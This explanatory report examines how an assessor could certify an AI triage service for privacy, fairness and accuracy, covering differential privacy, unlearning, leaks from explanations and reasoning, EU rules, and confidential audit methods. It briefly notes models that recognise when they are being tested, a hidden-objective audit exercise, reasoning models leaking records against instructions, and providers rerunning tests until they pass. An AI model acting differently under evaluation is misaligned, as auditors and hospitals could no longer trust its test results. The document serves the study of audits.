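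In ordinary training, each example pushes the model's parameters in the direction that would improve the model's prediction for that example. The usual method of private training makes two changes, which an assessor can look for in the code. It first limits the size of each push, so that no example can have a large effect. It then adds enough random noise to the sum of the pushes to hide whether any one of them was there. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, and an accounting program calculates the total $\varepsilon$ from the amount of noise, the number of steps and the chance that each example is used in a step.

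A differential privacy guarantee is unusually well suited to certification because the claim is exact and someone who understands nothing about the model's behaviour can check it. NIST's draft guidance calls certification particularly important for these guarantees because non-experts struggle to interpret them. NIST published the final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025. According to NIST, a lack of standards still made it hard to compare software vendors' promises.

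### What the protection costs

Sinha and colleagues trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. In 2025 it was the largest such model whose parameters anyone could download. They state a guarantee of $\varepsilon\le 2$ and $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$. If an observer initially puts the chance that a given text was in the training data at 1%, seeing the model can raise that estimate to only about 7%. Their extraction test found no memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every earlier Gemma model they tested.

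The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than individual people. A long document can fill several sequences, and some documents appeared in the training data up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. Someone described on many web pages therefore has much weaker protection than $\varepsilon=2$ suggests. That may be acceptable for web text, but a provider that trained on patients' notes in this way would have to limit or count the notes for each patient.

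The model is also much less capable than an ordinary one of the same size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three standard tests, with GPT-2, a much older model, for comparison.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
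| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues rate the model as roughly equal to ordinary models from five years earlier. Privacy does not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training recipe. The large drop in general knowledge makes sense because a fact that appears in only a few documents is much like a private detail during training, and the noise hides both. For the same reason, the noise can do more harm to predictions about small groups of patients.

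The triage provider could largely avoid this drawback by starting from an ordinary language model and applying differential privacy only when it adapts the model to patients' notes. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security, because the original model may already have memorised personal data from the web. That is a good reason not to call the whole model private. But the hospital is mainly concerned about the notes, and a certificate could cover only those if it identified them and someone had checked that the original training data did not include them.

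### Deleting a patient from a trained model

A patient from one of the hospitals that supplied the training data may later ask the provider to delete their record. An assessor can easily check that the record is gone from a database, but its effect on the model is much harder to find because training mixed it with the effects of every other record across all the parameters. The provider could retrain the model without the record, but doing this for every request would be very expensive. Researchers have therefore developed cheaper methods, called machine unlearning, which adjust the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the record.

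Wang and colleagues mention membership inference as a way to check whether unlearning worked. But the attacks in their study that need little compute detected only about 1% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If an assessor used one of them to look for deleted records, about 99% of the records would appear to be deleted even if the provider had done nothing. A test is informative only for records it could detect before the deletion. The provider could plant artificial records that the test can detect, but it might then delete those more thoroughly than the real ones.

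An unlearning method can also pass a test by hiding the record instead of removing its effect. If the method only makes the exact wording of a note unlikely, an extraction test will find nothing, but a differently worded question may still reveal the diagnosis. The best comparison is with a model retrained without the record, but unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of retraining. Developers can make this comparison for small models, which shows that a method can work but not that it worked for this patient's record.

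In 2022 Anvith Thudi and colleagues argued that nobody can tell from a model's parameters alone which data it was trained on, because training on different data can produce the same parameters. On this view, an assessor has to audit the training process, for example by checking records of what the provider's computers ran and on which data.

Differential privacy makes a single deletion less urgent. With $\varepsilon=1$ for each patient, the model is already close to what it would have been without any one of them. But the guarantee weakens with each further deletion request. For 50 patients together, it is $\varepsilon=50$, which guarantees nothing useful.

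A provider can avoid part of the problem by keeping patients' records out of training and letting the model look them up in a database when needed. Deleting a record is then an ordinary database operation that an assessor can check. But the service must have permission to open the records, so the hospital needs stronger evidence about what the service does with them.

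## When do explanation, fairness testing and privacy work against one another?

The hospital wants one certificate to cover accuracy, fair treatment and leaks. But a provider that does more to meet one requirement can make another harder to certify. For example, fuller explanations of the rankings can reveal whose notes the model was trained on.

### Explanations that reveal training records

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tested whether gradient explanations reveal which records a model was trained on. Training tends to make a model confident about those records, so small changes to them barely affect the output, and the numbers in their explanations are all small. For new records, the numbers tend to be larger and more spread out. An attacker can therefore guess that a record was in the training data if the variance of its explanation is below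 a threshold.

This attack worked on two of six data sets, one of shopping histories and one of hospital stays in Texas. On the other four it was no better than guessing. It also failed on explanations from LIME, but Shokri and colleagues don't find that wholly reassuring, because their models had memorised many training records and they argue that a good explanation should reflect this.

Explanations that give examples leak far more. A doctor might like to see the five earlier patients who most influenced a ranking, but showing them would reveal five training records. The researchers trained simple models on 2,000 records of diabetic hospital patients and asked for an explanation of each patient's own prediction. In 63% of cases, the patient's own record was among the five examples. The figure was 100% for children under ten, who made up only 0.2% of the data, or about four children per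 experiment. Unusual records influence a model more, so they appear in its explanations more often.

Explanations can also reveal the model itself. If a model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, its gradient is the list of weights, so a single gradient explanation reveals nearly the whole model. Larger networks are harder to copy. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, cites an experiment that Smitha Milli and colleagues published in 2019. Their copy of a network that recognised handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient explanations, compared with 1,000 ordinary answers.

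Better explanations may not always leak more private information. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that better feature attributions leak more, but Oksuz and colleagues reject this as a general rule because an explanation can be useful to a person and still lack the numbers an attack needs. They also point out that some attacks improved partly because the attack method was better. An assessor can isolate the effect of the explanations by running the same attack with and without them.

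The best reply to the whole problem is differential privacy. Anything computed only from a differentially private model has the same guarantee as the model, so the provider can give out any number of explanations without weakening the protection of the training patients. But that guarantee does not cover the model's secrets or the patient whose ranking is being explained. In the simple weighted model, the interventional Shapley value of input $i$ is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average, so anyone who knows the weights and averages can work backwards:

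$$\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x_i=\bar{x}_i+\frac{\phi_i}{w_i}$$

Suppose the average pulse is 80 and a linear model gives pulse a weight of 0.02. If an explanation attributes 0.8 points of a person's score to pulse, it reveals that their pulse is 120. Inputs to more complex models can only be reconstructed approximately, but researchers have done this using explanations from commercial services.

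The provider can also make explanations less precise before releasing them. *DeepLeak* (Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) reports methods that reduced leaks about whose data was used in training by 46.5% to 95% against the attacks tested, and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. For certification, a simpler remedy is to give detailed explanations only to an assessor bound by confidentiality, though this doesn't help a patient who wants to know why other people went first.

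### Reasoning that repeats someone else's record

A language model's written reasoning can leak personal details more directly, by repeating what the model has just read. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) told reasoning models to replace personal details with placeholders as they reasoned. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of the reasoning texts still contained such details. When the researchers made three models reason for longer, the final answers disclosed fewer personal details but the reasoning contained more. Removing the details from the reasoning afterwards made the models less useful.

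Newer models still have this problem. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) gave models the invented records of three people, with instructions to disclose each record only to its owner. In 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, another person's data appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. An extra instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

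A model can reveal sensitive information even by refusing to answer. Qwen3 32B refused to say whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who did not, so a refusal triples the odds that the person has a diagnosis. A filter that searches for names and numbers would find nothing to block in that refusal.

Private training does not cover this leak, so *SALT* (2025) proposes adjusting the model's activations while it reasons, which reduces the leakage. The provider could also hide the reasoning, but then the doctor loses the explanation. For triage, a more dependable solution is to have the model score one patient at a time and ordinary code sort the scores. The reasoning about one patient then cannot repeat another's notes, because the model is not given them.

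### Bias tests need data the provider may not hold

Testers need to know patients' ethnicity to check whether the service misses urgent cases more often in one ethnic group than in another. EU data protection law treats ethnicity as a special category of data, like health and religion, and in principle prohibits its use. Testers could instead change the ethnicity stated in a note and see whether the ranking changes. This doesn't require data on patients' actual ethnicity, but it would miss indirect effects, for instance if nurses write shorter notes about patients from one group.

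The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, addresses this conflict in a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems, which include emergency triage, may exceptionally use special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
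- The provider limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects it with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the provider documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.
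- The provider records why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The old rule covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use such systems, and to providers and users of other AI. This wider group may rely on the permission only if the bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The law does not require them to look for such bias.

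In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the extension in principle but feared abuse. The draft had replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary", and they wanted that change reversed. They also asked for examples and, for systems that are not high-risk, wanted the extension limited to cases where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious". The final law restores strict necessity and gives an example, tools that score applications for public permits, but does not adopt the phrase "sufficiently serious".

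Two of the conditions are sensible protections for patients, but they make the evidence harder for a certifier to verify. The article does not say whether an independent assessor counts as another party. If it does, the provider has to run the bias test itself while the assessor checks the program and sees only the totals, unless the test can be checked cryptographically. Because the data must be deleted, a second laboratory may be unable to repeat the March test, and the provider may need to collect the data again after it retrains the model in June.

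### Missing answers in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people by sex and by race or ethnicity. Applicants do not have to state these details, and the city does not let auditors infer them, so the data can be incomplete. The auditor leaves people with unknown details out of the comparison and reports how many there were.

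That can hide a large difference, as in this invented example, in which 600 of 1,000 applicants did not state their sex:

| | Stated their sex | Did not state it | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women selected | 60 of 200 (30%) | 45 of 300 (15%) | 105 of 500 (21%) |
| Men selected | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 180 of 500 (36%) |

The audit would report that women do exactly as well as men, but among all applicants the women's rate is 0.58 of the men's, below the 0.8 that US regulators commonly use as a warning sign. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which removes the people about whom least is known.

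In 2024 Lara Groves and colleagues published interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. They found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and the companies that build the tools. They also blamed the law's weaknesses partly on vague definitions.

Auditors elsewhere sometimes fill gaps in ethnicity data by estimating ethnicity from names and addresses. The errors may differ between groups, and the estimates are themselves sensitive. A voluntary survey that clearly explains its purpose is better if enough people answer. The audit should then report how much the results could change depending on the missing answers.

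### Privacy noise and small groups

The noise added in differentially private training can hide what a model should learn about small groups. Suppose each patient's record can shift the model's parameters by at most 1, and the noise is typically about 10. If the records of 2,000 patients with chest pain all shift the parameters in the same direction, the noise hardly matters. If only four patients have a rare illness, their records can shift the parameters by at most 4 in total, which is less than the noise. Much of the noise cancels out over thousands of training steps, but the small group remains at a disadvantage. The limit on each record's shift also tends to affect unusual records more, because the model makes larger errors on them, which would otherwise cause larger shifts.

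In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov trained a model to classify faces by gender, using 29,500 photographs of people with lighter skin and 500 of people with darker skin. The model was already less accurate for darker-skinned people, and private training widened the gap. In 2021 Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues found that large demographic groups disproportionately influenced the predictions of private models trained on hospital data.

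The best evidence to the contrary comes from Leonard Berrada and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who in 2023 took models already trained on other images and applied differential privacy only while adapting them. Their private medical classifiers performed within a few percentage points of the best non-private ones, with no larger gaps between demographic groups. In at least some cases, then, differential privacy need not harm some groups more than others, although the results may differ for free text.

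An assessor can check whether the noise makes the private model miss more cases in some groups by comparing its miss rate in each group with the rate for a version trained without noise. This comparison again requires data on the patients' ethnic background. Training without noise would not be safe for small groups either, since the children in the diabetes data were the easiest to expose.

### Logs as a new store of records

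Someone investigating why a patient waited four hours needs to know what the service received, which version of the model ran and what it returned. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. If the hospital sees 200 patients a day and each log entry contains the full note, six months of logs hold about 36,000 notes. A provider that kept patients' notes out of its model would still have these notes in its logs, where they would be easier to steal than from a model.

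Logs can also hold information that the service never showed to anyone. Otroshi Shahreza points out that they may keep a model's reasoning, including another person's record that was left out of the answer. Some systems feed earlier reasoning back into the conversation. In one test, the researcher removed the protected record but left the reasoning that had mentioned it, then asked the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations. Stored explanations need protection too, because someone could reconstruct a patient's pulse from them, and limiting queries would not stop a person who has already stolen them.

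A provider may not be free to delete its logs on schedule. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. The order lasted until September.

The provider can reduce the problem by logging less. An entry could contain the time, the model version, its settings, the ranking and a reference to the note in the hospital's records, along with a digital fingerprint that would show if anyone changed the note later. An investigator with permission could then run the same version on the same note. This works only if the provider keeps old versions and can reproduce their outputs exactly, which an assessor can test on a few past cases. Oksuz and colleagues recommend restricted access, encryption, limits on retention and a record of who opened each report. An ordinary security audit can check all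 of these.

### Can anyone certify that data is anonymous?

Müller raises a more basic objection to privacy certificates. Analysts can find out what a given method reveals about a given dataset, but not what a future method might reveal, or what the dataset might reveal when combined with another. Müller calls this deep opacity, because even an expert with full access and unlimited care cannot remove it. Only a dataset that contained no information could be proven to reveal nothing about the people in it.

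The argument rules out any certificate stating that nobody will ever identify a patient from the data. It is a weaker objection to the EDPB's test of anonymity, which is based on the means that people are reasonably likely to use. An assessor can judge those means as they stand in 2026 and give the certificate an expiry date.

An expiry date helps only if someone can still act on it. If the triage model runs on the provider's servers and a new attack appears in 2028, the provider can restrict access or switch the model off. But once the provider has published the notes or the model's parameters, anyone can keep a copy and attack it with the methods of 2036. Deep opacity therefore makes published data nearly impossible to certify, because an assessor would have to predict decades of research and every dataset that others might release.

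Differential privacy avoids the objection, and Müller suggests using it. In one version, each person answering a survey secretly tosses a coin, then answers truthfully on heads and picks yes or no with equal probability on tails. Someone whose true answer is yes says yes with probability ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, and someone whose true answer is no does so with probability ¼. A yes therefore multiplies the odds that the person's true answer is yes by at most three, which corresponds to $\varepsilon=\ln 3$, or about 1.1. No later dataset or faster computer can increase that factor.

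Müller overstates differential privacy by describing it as a guarantee that no method can lead back to an individual's data. The guarantee is weak when $\varepsilon$ is large, and general patterns combined with future data may still reveal a patient's illness. A certifier should therefore not call the result permanently anonymous, but can state a value of $\varepsilon$ without an expiry date if the training program was correct and the provider does not use the same notes again.

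## How can an assessor examine data and models they are not allowed to see?

An assessor has to read the training program to check a claimed value of $\varepsilon$. Checking other claims requires the training notes or the model's parameters. The provider may refuse to share any of these, sometimes for good reasons, so the assessor needs ways to gather evidence from them without seeing them.

### What black-box access leaves out

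*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes limits of black-box access. An assessor with only this access cannot study the parts of the triage service separately. If a filter corrects most of the model's bad rankings, the service may look sound until a new kind of case gets past the filter. The assessor also cannot retrain the model slightly to see whether a harmful ability that its developer tried to remove comes back.

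Casper and colleagues also want assessors to see material about how the developer built the system, such as training data, source code and internal test results. This can help an assessor decide what to test. For example, if all the doctors who labelled the training notes worked at one city hospital, it would make sense to test the system on notes about farm injuries.

Part of their argument relies on tools that read a model's internal states, but those tools did not help in Karvonen and colleagues' tests. Anthropic's exercise with a hidden objective supports the argument better.

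*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because this gives concrete evidence about the system itself. Its claim that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too strong, since some models now recognise when they are being tested. The two papers are compatible on the main point, because a certifier can require black-box tests and still state in the certificate what further access the assessor had, so that readers know which faults the assessor could have found.

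### Reasons to refuse access

Patients tell a nurse about their symptoms to get treatment, and few would expect an assessor to read the nurse's notes. The provider also has trade secrets to protect, above all the model's parameters, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying.

The assessor needs to keep the test questions out of the training data of future models. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 language models. An assessor who tests a model through the provider's ordinary interface sends every question in readable form. The provider can promise not to store the questions, but it might still do so by accident. The assessor could avoid this risk by running the model on its own computers, but as far as Trask and colleagues know,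 no outside evaluator has received a leading model's parameters in readable form for this purpose.

### What EU law lets a notified body see

For some high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires a check by a notified body. Annex VII sets out what that body may see, in three steps. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording:

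1. The notified body examines the technical documentation. Where relevant and necessary for its task, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate by remote connection.
2. It can demand more evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
3. It gets access to the model and its parameters only if this is necessary to assess conformity, all other reasonable means "have been exhausted and have proven to be insufficient", and it makes a reasoned request. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply.

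Article 78 requires notified bodies and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep confidential what they learn, including source code and trade secrets. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. If a police or asylum authority develops a high-risk system for its own work, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and only supervisors with security clearance may see it.

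The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, leaves Annex VII and Article 78 unchanged, but it allows the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to order companies under its direct supervision to give access to their systems and explain them. Under the regulation, the requirements that a notified body would check will apply later than planned, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system, so there is little experience with the three steps so far.

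The order of the steps protects the provider's parameters better than the patients' notes. A notified body can ask for the notes at the start but must try everything else before asking for the parameters. Remote access reduces the harm to patients because an assessor can run a program on the notes without reading them.

The condition for the third step is also awkward, because an assessor whose black-box tests found no faults has no obvious sign that the tests were insufficient, even if they could never have found the fault. In a reasoned request, the assessor should therefore identify a question that black-box tests cannot settle, such as whether a filter is hiding the model's errors.

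### On-site and remote access

The simplest way to protect a model is to have the assessor test it in a secure room set up by the provider. The assessor signs a confidentiality agreement and leaves with only the results. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 experts to inspect nuclear sites. They also argue that a provider's own staff may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another.

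An assessor can also work remotely. The provider supplies a mock model and invented notes in the same format as the real ones. The assessor uses these to write a test program, which the provider runs on the real model and notes before returning the results. The provider must check each request, because some harmless-looking numbers from inside a model can be used to reconstruct its parameters. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes about individual requests.

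The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a health data pilot between the NHS's disease registry and the US National Cancer Institute. Approved programs ran inside each organisation's own systems and returned only summary figures, such as counts and averages. A protected processor combined these so that neither side saw the other's figures. In a separate demonstration, the research group EleutherAI and the non-profit OpenMined showed that an outsider could examine a language model's non-public training data without receiving it.

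On-site and remote access allow almost any test on a model of any size, and they mainly require people's time. The hospital learns whatever the assessor puts in the report. But the provider controls the computer, so the assessor has to trust that the provider loaded the real notes and the model it sells. With remote access, the provider also sees the test program and any questions in it.

### Synthetic test data

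The provider or hospital can also give the assessor synthetic notes, which a program writes to resemble real ones. *P2NIA* (Bourrée et al., 2025) proposes such a scheme for fairness audits of online platforms. Outside auditors usually do not know who a platform's users are, so their samples may be unrepresentative and their estimates biased. Under the scheme, the platform supplies synthetic or local data, and the auditor does not have to query the system repeatedly.

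This gives the auditor a better idea of the users, but the information comes from the organisation under audit. A triage provider, for example, could leave out the short or badly written notes that its model handles worst. The hospital is a better source because it has less reason to leave them out.

Synthetic notes are also weaker evidence than the same number of real ones. Suppose a program learns from 2,000 real notes about urgent patients and writes a million new ones, and the service ranks them all correctly. Applying the $3/n$ formula to the million notes would put the miss rate below 0.0003%, but they are based on only 2,000 patients, and 2,000 cases without a miss support a limit of 0.15%. Even that may be too low, because the program may have left out the odd phrases that cause the model to make mistakes. If it reproduces those phrases, it may also reproduce details that identify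 a patient.

Synthetic notes cost little and work with a model of any size. An assessor who sends them through the ordinary service also tests whatever version is in use that day. They are best for developing a test that the assessor can then run on real notes.

### Protected processors

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that encrypts everything in its memory. The owner of the computer cannot read that memory, so an assessor can run test questions on a model there without seeing the model or revealing the questions to the model's owner.

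Each side first has to check what program will handle its secrets. The chip manufacturer builds a secret key into every chip. When the protected part of the chip starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs the list of fingerprints with a key derived from its secret key. An assessor can use the manufacturer's certificates to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, then compare the fingerprints with those of the expected program. The assessor sends the questions, in encrypted form, only after these checks. Trask and colleagues point out that a fingerprint shows only that some fixed program is running. To identify the program, somebody has to build it from its published source code and get the same fingerprint.

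Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that tests a model in this way and then links the result to the model in service:

1. If the model is too large, the protected processor makes a compressed version and signs a statement that it came from the original.
2. The provider loads the encrypted model, and the assessor loads the encrypted test program and questions. The processor runs the test and signs a record that connects the fingerprints of all three with the result. The record goes into a public log.
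3. In service, another protected processor loads the model only if its fingerprint matches the record. It signs each answer, so the user can check that the answer came from the model that was tested.

In triage, the hospital's software could check the signature on every ranking. If the provider replaced the certified March model with the June one, the fingerprints would no longer match. The check covers only what runs inside the protected processor, so it would not detect a fault in the software that fetches the notes.

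The prototype used a compressed version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The table compares the prototype with the same compressed model on an unprotected processor and with the uncompressed model on an unprotected graphics processor. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a general-knowledge test.

| | Protected processor | Unprotected processor, same number of cores | Graphics processor |
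|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Protection roughly doubled the price but slowed the model by only 10%. Most of the difference from the last column was because the prototype's protected processors were not graphics processors. At these rates, a test of 3,000 notes with 100 tokens each would take 45 hours and cost about $17, compared with 25 minutes and 36 cents for the setup in the last column. That is acceptable for a yearly test, but a nurse would wait almost a minute for each ranking.

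The loss of accuracy is a more serious problem. Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to the compression and a shorter input limit, and suggest that a provider could deploy the full model and use the audit of the compressed one as a valid approximation. But a signature that confirms where the compressed model came from does not show that it makes the same mistakes as the full model. A certifier should accept the audit result only for the version that was tested.

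Newer hardware removes most of these drawbacks. Graphics processors can now run in a protected mode. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this mode slows a Llama model with eight billion parameters by less than 7% and one with 70 billion hardly at all. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that extends across several linked graphics processors, so a model no longer has to fit on one.

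Checking which model is in service is also becoming practical. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft runs a language-model service in protected hardware and lets anyone verify which versions of the model, supporting software and standing instructions the company has approved.

The hospital still has to trust the manufacturer, which holds the keys used to prove each chip is genuine and writes low-level code that outsiders cannot inspect. Researchers have found weaknesses in several generations of protected hardware, so whoever checks a signature also has to reject versions with known flaws.

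### Secret questions for a secret model

In 2024 OpenMined tried a protected graphics processor with staff from the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic. Instead of a secret model and secret data, they used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a biology data set. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time proposing, reviewing and approving the computation.

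The first tests in which both sides had real secrets followed in 2026. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, older model whose parameters Google keeps private. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tested it with questions about hazards such as weapons and self-harm, taken from a reserve that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own secret questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

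Trask and colleagues describe a procedure in which one side rents the protected machine and both check its signature. Each uploads its encrypted material and code. The machine runs the test only after both have approved the code, sends the result to the agreed recipients, and shuts down. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the parameters, and Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the model's responses.

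The code itself may contain trade secrets, which makes approval difficult. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code while a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. They could not do this fully for Gemini because replacing Google's proprietary functions would have been too much work. AVERI knew about this limitation and accepted the arrangement.

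Google also ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the report of what software was running. The protection is meant to hold unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together, but here the cloud company also owned the model. The pilot therefore protected AVERI's questions well against an accidental leak, but much less well against a deliberate attempt by Google to see them. A neutral cloud company and an independent verification service would reduce this problem.

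The protection itself should slow the computation by less than 5%, and Trask and colleagues again found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacle. The largest models will need protected clusters of machines, which the team leaves to future work. The hospital could learn from such a test's certificate how the loaded model scored. But the procedure doesn't show that customers use the same model, so the provider would also need something like the third step of *Attestable Audits*. NIST is working with OpenMined on similar evaluations to inform voluntary standards.

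### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The provider runs the test on its own computers and proves mathematically that the result is correct, without revealing anything else about the model.

The statement has to take the form of a computation $C$ that everyone can see. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) describes the proof as showing that the prover knows a secret $w$ for which $C(w)=1$. For a fairness test, $w$ could be the model's parameters, with $C(w)=1$ exactly when

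$$H(w)=h\quad\text{and}\quad |r_A(w)-r_B(w)|\le 0.02$$

Here $H$ computes a fingerprint, $h$ is the fingerprint the provider has published, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the shares of test patients in groups A and B whom the model ranks as urgent. A valid proof shows that the model with this fingerprint ranks almost the same share of test patients in each group as urgent.

A dishonest provider that knew the test cases in advance could still cheat by training a model to be fair on exactly those cases. In *AudiFair*, Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) prevent this by combining such proofs with two older techniques. The provider first commits to its model, which fixes the model without revealing it. The provider and assessor then jointly produce random numbers that neither can control, and use them to generate the test data. The researchers claim that earlier schemes either let dishonest providers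 pass unfairly or required continuous audits involving real users.

For 10,000 cases with ten features each and a model made of 100 small decision trees, the provider needed 42 seconds to produce the proof, and the verifier needed two seconds to check it. That is fast enough for a points score based on pulse and temperature. Running this model on all 10,000 cases takes about three million simple comparisons, while a language model with eight billion parameters performs roughly eight billion multiplications for every token it reads or writes. Proving a comparison and proving a multiplication take different amounts of work, so these times can't be scaled up directly to estimate the time for a language model. But Schnabl and colleagues also describe proofs of this kind as orders of magnitude slower than protected hardware.

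The provider sees the assessor's test cases, because it has to run them through the model to make the proof. The method therefore works best when the assessor can generate new cases for each test. A proof about the March model also does not show that the same model is ranking patients in June. To show that, the provider would have to prove that each ranking, or at least each one in a random sample, came from the model with the published fingerprint.

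*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* checks fairness on the data that the service receives in use. It argues that a certificate for a fixed set of data gives no guarantee once the users change or the provider cheats. Masserova and colleagues see it as an advantage that their check finishes before any real user is involved. Both checks are useful for triage, because unfairness should be found before a model is used on patients, and the mix of patients then changes with the seasons.

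Zero-knowledge proofs of training show that a model was trained on a particular data set using a particular procedure. If they became practical for large models, a provider could use one to support a claimed $\varepsilon$ without showing anyone its notes. The proof would not establish whether the notes were genuine or complete.

### Joint computation on encrypted data

Two organisations can also calculate a result together without either one, or any single computer, seeing all the data. Suppose two hospitals want to know the total number of urgent patients the service missed, but neither will disclose its own number. The first had 12 misses. It picks 845 at random and pairs it with 167, because the two add up to 1,012, and keeping only the last three digits gives 12. The second had 7 misses and splits them into 390 and 617 in the same way.

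One server receives 845 and 390, which add up to 1,235, and keeps only the last three digits, 235. The other receives 167 and 617, which add up to 784. Adding 235 and 784 gives 1,019, and its last three digits give the total, 19. The numbers sent to each server look random, so they reveal nothing about either hospital.

Servers can also multiply split numbers, but they have to exchange messages to do so. A large neural network needs so many multiplications that these exchanges make the computation very slow. *PrivFair* (2022) describes software that uses the method for fairness audits and demonstrates it on simple statistical models and image networks, which are far smaller than today's language models.

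The method suits a bias test in which the hospital holds the patients' ethnicity and the provider holds the model, if the law permits this use of the data. The hospital learns the model's accuracy in each group without showing anyone a patient's record. It has to trust that the servers do not combine their parts, and that the provider entered the model it actually sells. A published fingerprint could help with the second problem, but the servers would have to check it as part of the encrypted computation, which would require more computation.

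### Whether the hidden test was any good

The cryptographic methods can prove only that a specified test gave a specified result on a specified model. A protected processor would sign a result showing no problems even if the test included far too few patients who needed an interpreter for the assessor to tell how often the service misses them.

A provider can also repeat a sound test until its service passes. A service that misses 1% of urgent patients has about a 5% chance of ranking all 300 urgent patients in a test correctly. If the provider runs the test 20 times with different patients, the chance of passing at least once is about 64%, and the signed record of that run will show no errors. Trask and colleagues mention a leading AI company that tried 27 private versions of its models on a public ranking and published only the best score. The assessor can prevent this by registering each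 test in advance and having the protected processor publish every result.

Secrecy makes a poor test harder to notice. Any doctor can point out that a public test has a wrong answer or includes no children among its cases, but with a secret test the hospital sees only a score and a fingerprint of the questions. The assessor can describe how it chose the cases, publish a few examples, and release the full set once the test is no longer in use. Until then, a second assessor or the accreditation body could review the questions in confidence.

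## What do today's AI certificates attest?

In late 2026 the triage provider can choose among several certificates and assessments with "AI" in their names. An outsider runs the service on test cases for some of them and only reads the provider's files for others. One common mark of compliance involves no outsider at all. The names rarely make these differences clear, so a hospital manager has to ask what a reader can conclude about the service from each one.

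### ISO/IEC 42001 and the provider's organisation

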